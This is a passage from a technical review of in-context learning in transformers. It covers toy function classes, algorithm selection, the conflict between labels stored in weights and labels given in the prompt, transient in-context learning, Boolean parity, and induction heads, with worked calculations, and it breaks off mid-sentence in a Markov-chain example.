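Sparse linear functions are a good test of whether a learner exploits structure shared by all tasks, because the optimum can be computed and least squares provides a baseline that ignores that structure. The functions are still linear, and the network cannot store which coordinates matter.

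### Decision trees

A decision tree computes its output by applying a series of tests to the input. In this class, each test checks whether one coordinate is positive. Garg and colleagues use full trees with four levels of tests and 16 leaves. They choose the coordinate for each of the 15 tests at random and draw each leaf's output from a standard Gaussian.

Greedy learning builds a decision tree from the top down, choosing at each node the question that most reduces the variance of the outputs within each branch. XGBoost adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Garg and colleagues tuned both methods for 100 examples. When greedy learning was given the full inputs, it did best with only two levels, which suggests that it could not reliably find the deeper questions.

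A short calculation, again this reference's own, shows why these trees are hard for the greedy method. Write $s$ for the sign of a coordinate, $+1$ or $-1$. Each leaf applies when four signs have particular values, and we can write this condition as a product of four factors $(1 \pm s)/2$. Multiplying out gives 16 terms of equal size: one constant, four single signs, six products of two signs, four products of three and one product of all four. Because leaf values are independent, these groups account for 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16 of the expected squared output. The top question accounts for only 1/16, or about 6%. With 100 examples, the most misleading of 20 irrelevant coordinates appears by chance to explain about 5%, so the greedy method often begins with the wrong question.

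The same shares imply that a constant plus a linear function of the signs leaves an error of 11/16, or 0.69, and that adding every product of two signs reduces it to 5/16, or 0.31. Some paths test the same coordinate twice, which lowers these errors to about 0.63 and 0.26. The transformer's error of 0.12 is well below both, so it must have learned interactions among at least three coordinates.

Part of the transformer's advantage on decision trees may come from repeated outputs. Without noise, the 100 outputs take at most 16 different values, and two examples with the same output almost certainly come from the same leaf. A transformer can learn to match equal outputs, while methods that compare variances make little use of this information. Adding noise to the outputs would show how much this matters. Garg and colleagues suggest that researchers might extract a new tree-learning algorithm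 from the trained network, but it would be worth checking first that the algorithm does not depend on exact repetition.

Campbell and colleagues also found that architectures scored differently on decision trees. They used a trained GPT-2 as the baseline because it was the best predictor available. Most models scored about 1, but Mamba scored 0.83 and was still improving when training ended, and GPT-2 with a different normalisation scored 0.11. Each score again comes from a single run, and the scores may reflect how fast the models learn more than how well they can eventually perform.

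Decision trees are useful for studying interactions between input features, or rules that change abruptly from one region of the input space to another. Their main weakness is that the lowest possible error is unknown, so nobody can say how far an error of 0.12 is from it. The questions at a tree's nodes also change with every task, so trees are a poor model of the knowledge a language model brings to a prompt.

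### Small neural networks

For the third class, Garg and colleagues draw networks of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} a_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The entries of each $w_i$ are standard Gaussians, and each $a_i$ is Gaussian with variance 2/100. The baseline is a new network of the same shape, trained for 5,000 steps on the examples in the prompt. With 100 examples, both the baseline and the transformer reach an error of 0.17. This seems to show that one pass through a transformer can replace training a nonlinear network. How impressive this is depends on how nonlinear the targets are, which we calculate below.

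Any number $z$ satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z/2 + |z|/2$. The target is therefore

$$f(x) = \frac12 \sum_i a_i\, w_i^\top x \;+\; \frac12 \sum_i a_i\, |w_i^\top x|,$$

and the first sum is an ordinary linear function. For a standard Gaussian $z$, the expected square of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is 1/2 and that of $z/2$ is 1/4, so the linear part carries half. The other part, $|z|/2$, has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, whose square is $1/(2\pi)$. A constant therefore carries a share of $1/\pi$, or 0.32. What remains is

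$$1 - \frac12 - \frac1\pi \approx 0.18.$$

The length of $w_i$ scales all three parts by the same factor, and the output weights $a_i$ are independent with mean zero, so the shares also hold on average for the whole network.

With unlimited examples, the best linear fit with a constant term would thus score about 0.18, hardly worse than the transformer's 0.17. A linear fit to the same 100 examples would have to estimate 21 coefficients and would score about 0.23. The transformer has therefore learned something nonlinear, but a linear fit with a constant term can achieve most of the fall from 1 to 0.17. The least-squares baseline that Garg and colleagues define has no constant term, so it cannot score below 0.5 on this class and makes linear prediction look much worse than it is.

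*On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) gives another reason to use this yardstick. It proves that linear attention of any depth, without feed-forward layers, does no better on a nonlinear target than the best linear fit. Such a model could approach 0.18 here without being able to learn any nonlinear function.

The small gain may be due to the prompts rather than the transformer. Quadratic terms account for nearly all of the remaining 0.18 ($1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.16). A quadratic function of 20 variables has 210 coefficients for its squares and products, which 100 examples cannot determine. With five variables there would be only 15 such coefficients, so 100 examples would make a much better test.

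An experimenter can also isolate the nonlinear part by averaging the predictions at $x$ and $-x$, which cancels the linear part. A learner that has fitted only a line and a constant gives the same average for every $x$, while the true average varies with $x$.

The large linear part also helps explain why Garg and colleagues' transformer, which was trained on neural networks, learned linear functions when given prompts made from them. The table compares the transformer with a two-layer network trained on each prompt and with ridge regression.

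| Examples | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on random networks | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Two-layer network trained on the examples | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 7.3 (estimate) | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The last row is this reference's estimate of the error of ridge regression, from a formula that is exact only in high dimensions. The estimate treats the nonlinear part of the training targets as noise. That part has variance 3.6 and the linear weights have variance 0.5, so the best penalty is their ratio, 7.3. Ridge regression with this penalty doesn't fit the examples exactly, even when they come from a linear function. The transformer's errors are close to this row, while exact least squares would have zero error from 20 examples on. The transformer's success on linear functions is therefore what one would expect of a network trained to estimate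 noisy linear functions, and is weak evidence of a general ability to transfer.

The 12 architectures of Campbell and colleagues all scored between 1.12 and 1.13 on this class, but between 0.11 and 1.02 on decision trees. They all scored at least 0.995 on linear regression, so they presumably learned the linear part of this class and little else. Scores above 1 mean little here, because the baseline network trained for only 1,000 steps on one example at a time.

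*In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) extends the targets to random convolutional networks, which apply one small filter across an image, and random four-layer vision transformers. The in-context learner matched or outperformed new networks trained on the same examples, and its advantage was largest when there were few examples. These comparisons need a linear baseline too, since a filter followed by a ReLU can also have a large linear part.

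*Probing In-Context Learning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used sums of Gaussian bumps, which are smooth but local, as targets. On average, the transformer did better than always predicting zero, but its error was unstable and sometimes higher than that baseline's. Doubling the inputs or adding examples helped. Most of the training runs lasted 50,000 steps, a tenth of the usual length, so the instability might go away with longer training.

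Random networks are useful for studying nonlinear functions with no particular structure, if the prompts are long enough or the dimension low enough for the nonlinear part to be learnable. In the standard 20-dimensional version, learning them is mostly noisy linear regression. They also have the rotational symmetry described earlier, so the learner has almost nothing specific to store.

### One transformer for several classes

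A language model receives prompts containing many kinds of task, without labels identifying the kind. Bai and colleagues studied this problem as in-context algorithm selection, in which one transformer uses different learning methods on different prompts. They proved that transformers can do this in two ways.

The first approach is to test the methods on some of the examples. The transformer fits several ridge regressions, each with a different penalty, to part of the prompt, measures their errors on the rest, and predicts with the best one or an average of the nearly best. For linear functions with several possible noise levels, its error exceeds the Bayes-optimal error by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as the cube root of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples, so eight times as many examples halve this bound.

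The other way is to look at the outputs before fitting anything. If they are all 0 or 1, the transformer uses logistic regression, a standard classification method. Otherwise it uses least squares. A single attention layer can do this check.

Bai and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on 20-dimensional linear functions whose noise had a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. The weights had variance 1/20, so the best ridge penalties were 0.2 and 5, respectively. With any number of examples, the model came close to ridge regression with the best penalty at both noise levels, which no single penalty could do. Models trained on one noise level did well on that level and worse on the other. A second model, trained on a mixture of regression and classification tasks, nearly matched least squares on the regression tasks and logistic regression on the classification tasks.

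Akyürek and colleagues found that a transformer trained at one noise level uses the right penalty for it. That transformer could store the penalty in its weights, but the models here have to infer the noise level from the prompt. Because the experiments here measure only predictions, they don't show that the trained models hold back examples for testing or check the outputs first, as the constructions do.

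Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, argue that no selection step is needed. If training prompts come from several classes, the Bayes-optimal prediction is an average of the best predictions for each class:

$$\hat y = \sum_i q_i\, \hat y_i, \qquad q_i \propto \pi_i\, p_i(P).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the share of training prompts from class $i$, and $p_i(P)$ is the probability density of the prompt $P$ under class $i$. Examples gradually shift the weights $q_i$ towards the right class.

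They tested this with two classes of linear functions in 10 dimensions. The first weight is 3 in one class and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine are standard Gaussians in both. If the only example has every coordinate equal to 1 and an output of 1, the nine Gaussian weights add variance 9, so the odds in favour of 3 are $e^{(16-4)/18}$, or about 2 to 1. Averaging over the two classes then gives an estimate of 0.96 for the first weight, with an expected squared error of 8. A learner that selected the likelier class would estimate 3, with an expected squared error of 12.

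The trained transformer almost exactly matched the averaging predictor at every prompt length, both in its errors and in the weights that Panwar and colleagues recovered from its predictions. They also trained transformers on mixtures of function classes that included sparse functions, neural networks and decision trees. Each transformer did about as well on every class in its mixture as a transformer trained on that class alone.

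This is good evidence against an early, all-or-nothing choice of class. It is weaker evidence that recognising the task and solving it are one process, since a network could compute a separate prediction for each class and average them at the end. The validation method of Bai and colleagues also allows averaging. We would have to look inside the network to decide between these accounts. The result also doesn't mean that transformers are Bayes-optimal in general. The sparse functions above are a counterexample, though Panwar and colleagues limit their claim to networks with enough capacity for the problem.

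Averaging can also produce a preference for simple explanations. *In-Context Occam's Razor* mixes linear functions of all coordinates with functions that use only half as many. For example, with two coordinates and standard Gaussian weights, an input of $(1, 1)$ with output 0.5 can be fitted by a function of the first coordinate alone or by a function of both. The richer class spreads its probability over a wider range of outputs, so the simpler class gets a weight of 57%. If the output were 2, the simpler class would get 34%, because large outputs are more likely under the richer class.

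Such preferences depend on the training data. Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on sums of waves, and the transformers favoured low frequencies only when these had been more common in training. When the training data was varied enough, their transformers also learned function classes they had not seen, and some did this better early in training than later.

A mixture of classes is the right choice for studying how a model identifies the type of task it is given. Each class should have a computable optimum, because otherwise the weights $q_i$ will be unknown. In the usual mixtures, each prompt belongs wholly to one class and contains no instruction that could identify it, so these mixtures lack a class boundary that matters to a language model.

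### Storing the hidden layer or showing it in the prompt

Random networks are hard to learn from 100 examples partly because each has 2,100 unknown weights, 2,000 in the hidden layer and 100 in the output layer. Guo and colleagues remove most of this difficulty by keeping the hidden layers fixed and changing only the linear function on top. If a transformer has stored a fixed layer of 100 units, 100 noiseless examples are generally enough to determine the whole function.

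*Transformers with Signatures* (2026) combines this idea with sparsity. Its inputs are paths, such as the values of a quantity over time. Its fixed features are the terms of each path's signature, a list of integrals that summarises the path's shape. Each task depends on only a few of these features, so the transformer runs Lasso on the full set. The paper proves that an approximate Lasso solution recovers the right coefficients even when the observations depend on one another, as long as the features' averages and correlations in the prompt stay close to their expected values.

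Functions with a fixed representation are the best of these classes for studying how a transformer combines stored knowledge with examples. However, the two never conflict in this class, because the stored knowledge concerns the inputs and the examples supply everything else.

*Dissecting Chain-of-Thought* (2023) uses new hidden layers in every task, but each example in the prompt contains the input, the output of every hidden layer and the final output. This imitates chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples given to a language model include the steps that lead to the answer. The paper constructs a transformer that filters the prompt to keep only the values before and after one step. The transformer can then learn that step as a simpler problem and repeat the process for the next step.

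If a prompt also showed the 100 hidden values for each example, 100 examples would be enough to determine one of Garg and colleagues' two-layer networks completely, by this reference's own calculation. Without the hidden values, the same number of examples left an error of 0.17. Each positive hidden value gives a linear equation for one unit's 20 weights. A unit is positive on about half the examples, so 100 examples give about 50 equations for those 20 weights. They also give 100 equations for the 100 output weights.

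Much of this gain comes from extra information, since every example now contains 101 numbers to learn from instead of one. The class is therefore useful for studying prompts with worked solutions. It is less useful for studying language models that reason step by step without being shown how, because the toy model never has to determine which steps to take or how many.

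## Labelled classification and the pull between stored knowledge and the prompt

A language model's stored knowledge can conflict with the examples in its prompt. For example, a model learns in training that "a delightful film" is praise, but a prompt can label such reviews "negative". Some models then follow the prompt and others follow their training. This conflict never arises in the function classes of the previous section, but labelled classification can reproduce it in a toy model.

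### Random and flipped labels in language models

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models prompts with 16 labelled examples, then replaced the labels with random ones. They tested models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets. Scores fell by at most about 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

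With two possible labels, about half of randomly chosen labels are still right, so making every label wrong is a harsher test. On multiple-choice tasks, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of having examples when every label was wrong. On classification, its performance dropped by nearly 10%, but it still did better than with no examples.

When Min and colleagues instead replaced the example inputs with unrelated text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Showing the models what kind of text to expect and which labels were possible apparently mattered more than showing which label belonged to which text.

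The pairing of inputs with labels in the prompt affects larger models more. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed every label in the prompt but graded the answers by the original labels, so a model that follows the prompt should score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%; reversing all its answers would have brought it to 9.7%. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%, while small models hardly changed. GPT-3, the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, fell only to about chance, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

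Wei and colleagues also replaced the label words with "foo" and "bar", which have no stored meaning that could help with the task. This lowered accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, improved PaLM's scores with "foo" and "bar". But the tuned models' scores with reversed labels never fell below chance, probably because instruction tuning uses ordinary label words, which strengthens their stored meanings.

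Models can also follow the prompt only partially. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with the original ones. If they had learned what the labels meant only from the prompt, they would have done equally well with both.

All these measurements date from 2022 and 2023. The trend with size suggests that models from 2025 and 2026 would follow flipped labels more readily, but these models also go through much more tuning after pretraining, which had the opposite effect on PaLM. The figures therefore shouldn't be quoted for current models without repeating the tests.

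### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) explains such results by separating two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the examples and applying what the model already knows, which is possible even with random labels. Task learning means learning a pairing of inputs and labels that did not occur in pretraining. In experiments with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, task recognition did not improve with larger models or more examples, but task learning improved with both. This fits the earlier results, since models given random labels can rely only on task recognition, and Min and colleagues saw little gain beyond eight examples.

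Mao and colleagues consider this distinction narrower than their own distinction between recognising a skill and learning one, because it depends on how rearranging the labels changes performance. The difference matters when labels are flipped. A model that calls good reviews "negative" because the examples in the prompt are labelled that way has learned a new pairing, but it may be judging the reviews as usual and swapping the two words, in which case it has not learned a new function. Flipped labels are therefore good evidence that the prompt affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the model can learn an unfamiliar task.

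### A class in which the two sources can disagree

In the toy version of labelled classification, each item belongs to a class and each class has a label. The items can be pictures of handwritten characters, where all drawings of one character form a class.

A network can store fixed labels in its weights but has to read new ones from the examples. If the labels are fixed and the query's class also appears among the examples, both methods work, and you can't tell from the training loss alone which one the network uses.

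A prompt with three items can. Suppose the character α always had the label 24 in training and β always had 25. The test prompt swaps them:

> α → 25, β → 24, α →

A network that uses in-context learning outputs 25, and one that uses in-weights learning outputs 24. The table compares this test with three other prompts.

| Prompt | Answer from the examples | Answer from the weights |
|---|---|---|
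| Ordinary: α → 24, β → 25, α → | 24 | 24 |
| Swapped labels: α → 25, β → 24, α → | 25 | 24 |
| New labels: α → 0, β → 1, α → | 0 | 24 |
| Class missing: γ → 31, δ → 40, α → | none | 24 |

Each of the last two prompts tests a single ability, so a network could pass both. The swapped labels show which ability the network relies on when the two conflict.

### Training data that favour the prompt

Language model pretraining is not designed to teach in-context learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used this toy class to find out which features of text might produce it. Their items came from Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every prompt held eight labelled drawings and a query, and the labels stayed fixed throughout training. They trained a 12-layer transformer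 with about 830,000 parameters for 500,000 steps.

Text is bursty, meaning a rare word, such as a surname, tends to occur several times in one article and then not for a long time. In the bursty prompts of Chan and colleagues, the query's class appeared three times among the examples. A second class also appeared three times, so copying the most common label would not work. In the other prompts, the classes were random and the query's class was usually missing from the examples. A higher share of bursty prompts led to more in-context learning and less in-weights learning.

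Burstiness alone was not enough. With 90% of prompts bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and mirroring the characters. With more classes, each one appears less often, so its label is harder to store. Giving each class several possible labels, with one used consistently within a prompt, had a similar effect. Greater variety among the drawings of a class also improved in-context learning. It made the drawings harder to match, but it hindered in-weights learning more.

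The resulting networks labelled characters they had never seen in training almost as well as familiar ones. In this setting, in-context learning clearly involved more than recalling stored pairings.

So far, networks that learned well in context were poor at storing labels in their weights, and vice versa, whereas language models are good at both. Training on classes with skewed frequencies let one network do both. Word frequencies are skewed in this way. They roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the $r$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ close to 1. When all classes were equally frequent ($\alpha = 0$), the network learned only in context. With $\alpha = 1$, it learned in context and also stored the labels of the ten most common classes. In-context learning declined when the skew was stronger.

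The exponent matters so much because it determines what share of the items comes from the most common classes. Among 12,800 classes, the ten most common account for 0.08% of the items when $\alpha = 0$, 29% when $\alpha = 1$ and 94% when $\alpha = 2$. Of these three values, only $\alpha = 1$ gives both classes common enough to memorise and many items from classes that are too rare to memorise.

The match with natural language is suggestive, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best exponent may depend on the training setup. Their main score for in-context learning counts only outputs for the two labels in the prompt. When they counted all outputs, the network with $\alpha = 1$ scored lower because it often gave a label that was not in the prompt. It could answer from stored knowledge or from the prompt, but it did not reliably choose the right source.

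Recurrent networks, which read a prompt one item at a time and have no attention, never learned in context on these data, even after a search over training settings. This doesn't show that attention is necessary in general, since Tong and Pehlevan's plain networks learned in context in a different setup.

### Why the ability appears suddenly

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced most of these effects in a much simpler system. The items are random 63-dimensional vectors that vary slightly within each class. The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. There are 32 possible labels, and each prompt contains eight labelled items.

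In-context learning developed in two stages when the training data encouraged it. Accuracy first rose slowly as the network learned to pick one of the labels in the prompt at random, which raises the chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Then it jumped to nearly 100%. At the jump, each label began to attend to the item before it, and the query began to attend to the label whose item matched. These two attention patterns form an induction head, which the next section describes.

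To explain the jump, Reddy reduces the network to three numbers that start at zero. The number $a$ is the strength of the first attention pattern, $b$ is the strength of the second, and $c$ measures how strongly the classifier favours the labels that attention passes on. With $N$ labelled items in the prompt and $L$ possible labels, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-z} + (L-N)\,e^{-z'}\right),$$

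$$z = \frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}\,c, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N}\,c, \qquad y = \frac{e^a}{e^a + N}\,b.$$

The term with $N-1$ comes from the wrong labels in the prompt, and the term with $L-N$ from the labels that are not in it. At the start, the slope of the loss with respect to $c$ is $-(L-N)/(L(2N+1))$, or about −0.044 for $L = 32$ and $N = 8$. The slope with respect to $b$ is zero until $c$ has grown, and the slope with respect to $a$ is zero until $b$ has grown. Training therefore raises $c$ first, in a slow stage during which the loss moves from $\log 32$ towards $\log 8$. As $c$ grows, training begins to change $b$ and then $a$, and the loss then falls steeply.

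If every possible label appears in every prompt, $L = N$ and all three slopes are zero at the start. Guessing at random from the prompt's labels is then no better than guessing at random from all labels, so there is no easy first stage. Reddy tested this case in a less simplified network with eight labels, and only two of six runs learned to use the prompt properly. Experimenters who want in-context learning to appear should therefore use more possible labels than any one prompt contains.

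Later work supports the role of nonlinear attention in the jump. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), which analyses how the first of the two patterns forms, the loss drops discontinuously with softmax attention but continuously with linear attention. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the prompt length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that time. A training run with long prompts that shows no in-context learning may therefore have been stopped too early.

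### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the Omniglot experiment with 1,600 classes and only bursty prompts, so that the examples always contained the answer. They trained for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long as Chan and colleagues had. Accuracy on prompts with new labels rose and then declined, while accuracy on prompts without the query's class slowly increased. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the decline.

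Several changes delayed the decline. One comparison divided 256,000 drawings into either 12,800 classes of 20 or 1,600 classes of 160. In-context learning was stronger and declined more slowly with more classes, much as a larger task pool favoured ridge regression. Class frequencies that followed a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1 also delayed the decline, but with an exponent of 2 in-context learning never appeared. Wider networks lost the ability more slowly, while extra layers made no consistent difference.

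Only regularisation seemed to stop the decline of in-context learning, and it left little or no in-weights learning. It helped when Singh, Chan and colleagues applied it to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers. This suggests that the network stores labels mainly outside attention, and that in-context learning lasts when regularisation penalises storing them.

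In-context learning did not fade in Reddy's simulations. Reddy suggests that it fades in larger networks because they slowly memorise a finite training set, which his small network, trained on endlessly varied items, could not do. But fading may not require finite data. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives a simple theoretical model in which in-context learning appears and then fades even with unlimited data. Rare classes favour in-context learning at first, because the network has trained on too few examples to store their labels reliably. With enough training, it can store these labels too, and in-context learning fades.

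Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked more closely at what replaces in-context learning. They used a network with two attention layers, 12,800 classes and prompts with two labelled items. In the test with swapped labels, the network's answers first matched the labels in the prompt and later those from training, as expected. But when the right label was missing from the prompt, the network did barely better than chance, which showed that it had not switched to pure in-weights learning.

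A fifth kind of prompt showed what it was doing:

> γ → 24, δ → 31, α →

Here α is missing from the examples, but its training label, 24, is attached to another character. The final network gave the right label in 98.7% of such prompts. It used the prompt as a list of possible labels and its weights to match one to the query. Tests with only swapped labels would have made this mixture look like in-weights learning.

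The same experiments help explain why in-context learning appears even though the network later abandons it. Both strategies use the same second layer, which finds a label and copies it, and differ mainly in the first. Networks trained only on prompts with new labels learned slowly, although in-context learning was the only method that could work. They learned quickly when Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues gave them the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training. Progress towards the final strategy therefore makes in-context learning easier to reach. By contrast, *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) treats the parts of a network that memorise and generalise as largely independent, and attributes the outcome to how fast each learns. Its small transformer learned a different synthetic task, so it is still unclear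 how much the two strategies usually share.

In-context learning persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer network when one of the examples was the same drawing as the query. A plausible reason is that matching different drawings of a character is never perfect, which gives stored labels a small advantage. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) also found that exact repetitions in training sequences promote in-context learning. Text is full of exact repetitions because a word usually has the same tokens each time, which may be one reason to expect in-context learning to fade less in language models.

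It is not known whether language models lose in-context learning in this way. Singh, Chan and colleagues did not test language models, though they saw the same decline when they replaced the drawings with clusters of word vectors from LLaMA models. They note that natural text has many rare words and skewed frequencies, both of which delayed the decline in their experiments. One could test this directly by giving prompts with swapped labels to versions of one language model saved at different stages of pretraining.

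### What labelled classification captures and leaves out

In labelled classification, unlike linear regression, a model can draw the same answer from two competing sources, its stored knowledge and the prompt. This makes the class the natural choice for studying when a model relies on its prompt over its training, and how the training data affect this. The mixed strategy also resembles the behaviour Min and colleagues found in language models, where the set of possible labels mattered more than their pairing with the inputs, but nobody has shown that the language models used the same mechanism.

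The toy task differs from language mainly in that its labels have no meaning beyond their pairing with a class. Nothing about the shape of α suggests the number 24, so a network has to store each of the 12,800 pairings separately. A language model can label a review it has never seen because "positive" is related to the words in the review and to many others. This kind of stored knowledge is probably harder for a few examples to override. The toy task can therefore show how the frequency of a pairing affects the outcome, but not how the meaning of a label does.

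Every prompt also contains the same kind of task, so the network never has to recognise whether it should judge sentiment, translate or answer a question. An experimenter could add the need to recognise the task by giving each item two properties, such as shape and colour, so that the network has to infer from the examples which one determines the label.

These prompts also contain no instructions, whereas a user can tell a language model that a familiar word has an unusual meaning. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) analyses a related case in which the instruction itself is unfamiliar, such as "revert" used to mean "reply". In the paper's theory, examples of a task known from pretraining can outweigh one such instruction, because each example adds evidence while the misleading effect of the instruction stays the same. If every example comes with a different unfamiliar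 instruction, the misleading effects can also add up, and more examples may not help.

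## Boolean functions, Markov chains and formal languages

Inputs in regression prompts usually come from a continuous distribution, so the same input practically never recurs. But symbols often recur, so a network can find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what followed it, or count what followed it each time. For some classes, the best predictor is little more than a table of these counts.

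### Boolean functions

Boolean functions are the closest to regression, because the prompt is still a list of input-output pairs followed by a query. Each input is a list of bits, and each output is a single bit. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from scratch on several classes of these functions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the transformer and two baselines. One baseline is a small network trained by gradient descent on the examples in a single prompt, and the other copies the answer of the most similar example.

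| Class | Examples | Transformer | Network trained on the examples | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions, 28 bits | 69 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 |
| Three conjunctions joined by "or", 28 bits | 99 | 95.2 | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| Weighted votes with integer weights, 20 bits | 69 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 70.0 |
| Parity of 2 bits out of 10 | 139 | 53.7 | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| Parity of 3 bits out of 20 | 139 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 55.3 |
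| Parity of any subset of 20 bits | 139 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 49.2 |

A conjunction outputs 1 only when certain bits have certain values, for example when the second bit is 1, the sixth is 0 and the seventh is 1. A learner can find these conditions by elimination. With 28 bits there are 56 possible conditions, two for each bit. Each example with output 1 rules out the conditions its input violates, so the first such example rules out 28. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the transformer needed about as many examples as known learning algorithms for conjunctions, though this doesn't show that it works by elimination.

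A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset are 1. We can write it as

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_{20}\, x_{20} \pmod 2,$$

where each weight is 1 if the bit belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. This is noiseless linear regression in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Slightly more than 20 random examples usually determine all the weights, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds them. The transformer of Garg and colleagues almost perfectly solved the ordinary version in 20 dimensions, but on parities transformers only guess.

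The difference probably comes from how training finds a solution. A linear fit with slightly wrong weights gives slightly wrong answers, so gradient descent can improve it gradually. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess with one wrong weight is no better than chance, and the training loss gives almost no indication of how to improve it.

A lack of capacity can't fully explain the failure on parity. With 2 relevant bits out of 10, copying the nearest example's answer gives 81.7% accuracy, because a close neighbour usually agrees on both relevant bits. Transformers can learn this rule, since they reached 100% accuracy on a separate task whose labels followed it. But transformers trained on the parity task didn't learn even this partial solution.

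Better examples also removed the problem for parities with few relevant bits. A teaching sequence is a short list of examples that fits only one function in the class. For a parity of $k$ bits, $k$ examples are enough. When every training prompt began with a teaching sequence, the transformers answered all later queries correctly. Transformers trained on ordinary conjunction prompts couldn't use teaching sequences, and those trained only on teaching sequences did badly on prompts without them. A transformer trained on both kinds of prompt came close to the best performance on each.

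Boolean functions are useful for studying which learning procedures transformers can learn through training, because learning theory gives the number of examples each class requires. Researchers can also give the same prompts to a language model. In 2023, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 matched or beat the nearest-neighbour rule on functions of up to 7 bits, and GPT-4 slightly beat it on 15-bit functions. The comparison needs repeating with newer models.

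### Finding and copying with an induction head

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

The first step depends on an earlier attention layer, so the circuit needs two. Attention selects tokens by the contents of their internal vectors, and the vector for "sat" initially contains nothing resembling "cat". A head in the earlier layer therefore adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The induction head at the final "cat" can then find "sat" by its record that "cat" came before. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, because it follows a general procedure and doesn't rely on stored pairs.

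Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, broadly defined, in large language models. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed during the same short period of training when the in-context learning score rose sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the rise moved too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced the score. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational.

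*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing induction heads from pretrained language models that read artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted at chance level, while a model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The models therefore need induction heads to predict these sequences well, though the sequences contain little else for a model to use.

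Olsson and colleagues also suggested that the same kind of circuit can match tokens that are similar but not identical. Bhattamishra and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2. They froze its weights, trained only new input and output layers, and gave it the nearest-neighbour task. It reached almost perfect accuracy, and some heads attended to the label of the most similar earlier input. A frozen transformer with random weights did little better than chance. The new input layer handled each input separately, so the frozen layers, which had learned only from text, must have compared the inputs.

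### Markov chains and counting

In a Markov chain of order 1, the next symbol depends at random on the current one. Copying whatever came next last time can then be wrong, and a good predictor has to estimate probabilities. Suppose a chain with two states, A and B, has produced

> A B A B A A B A B B A →

To predict the next symbol, count what followed each symbol so far.

| Current symbol | Followed by A | Followed by B |
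|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 |

The sequence ends in A, so only the first row matters. Let $p$ be the probability that B follows A, and assume that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 was equally likely when the chain was drawn. After four moves to B and one to A, the probability density of $p$ is proportional to $p^4(1-p)$. Its mean is

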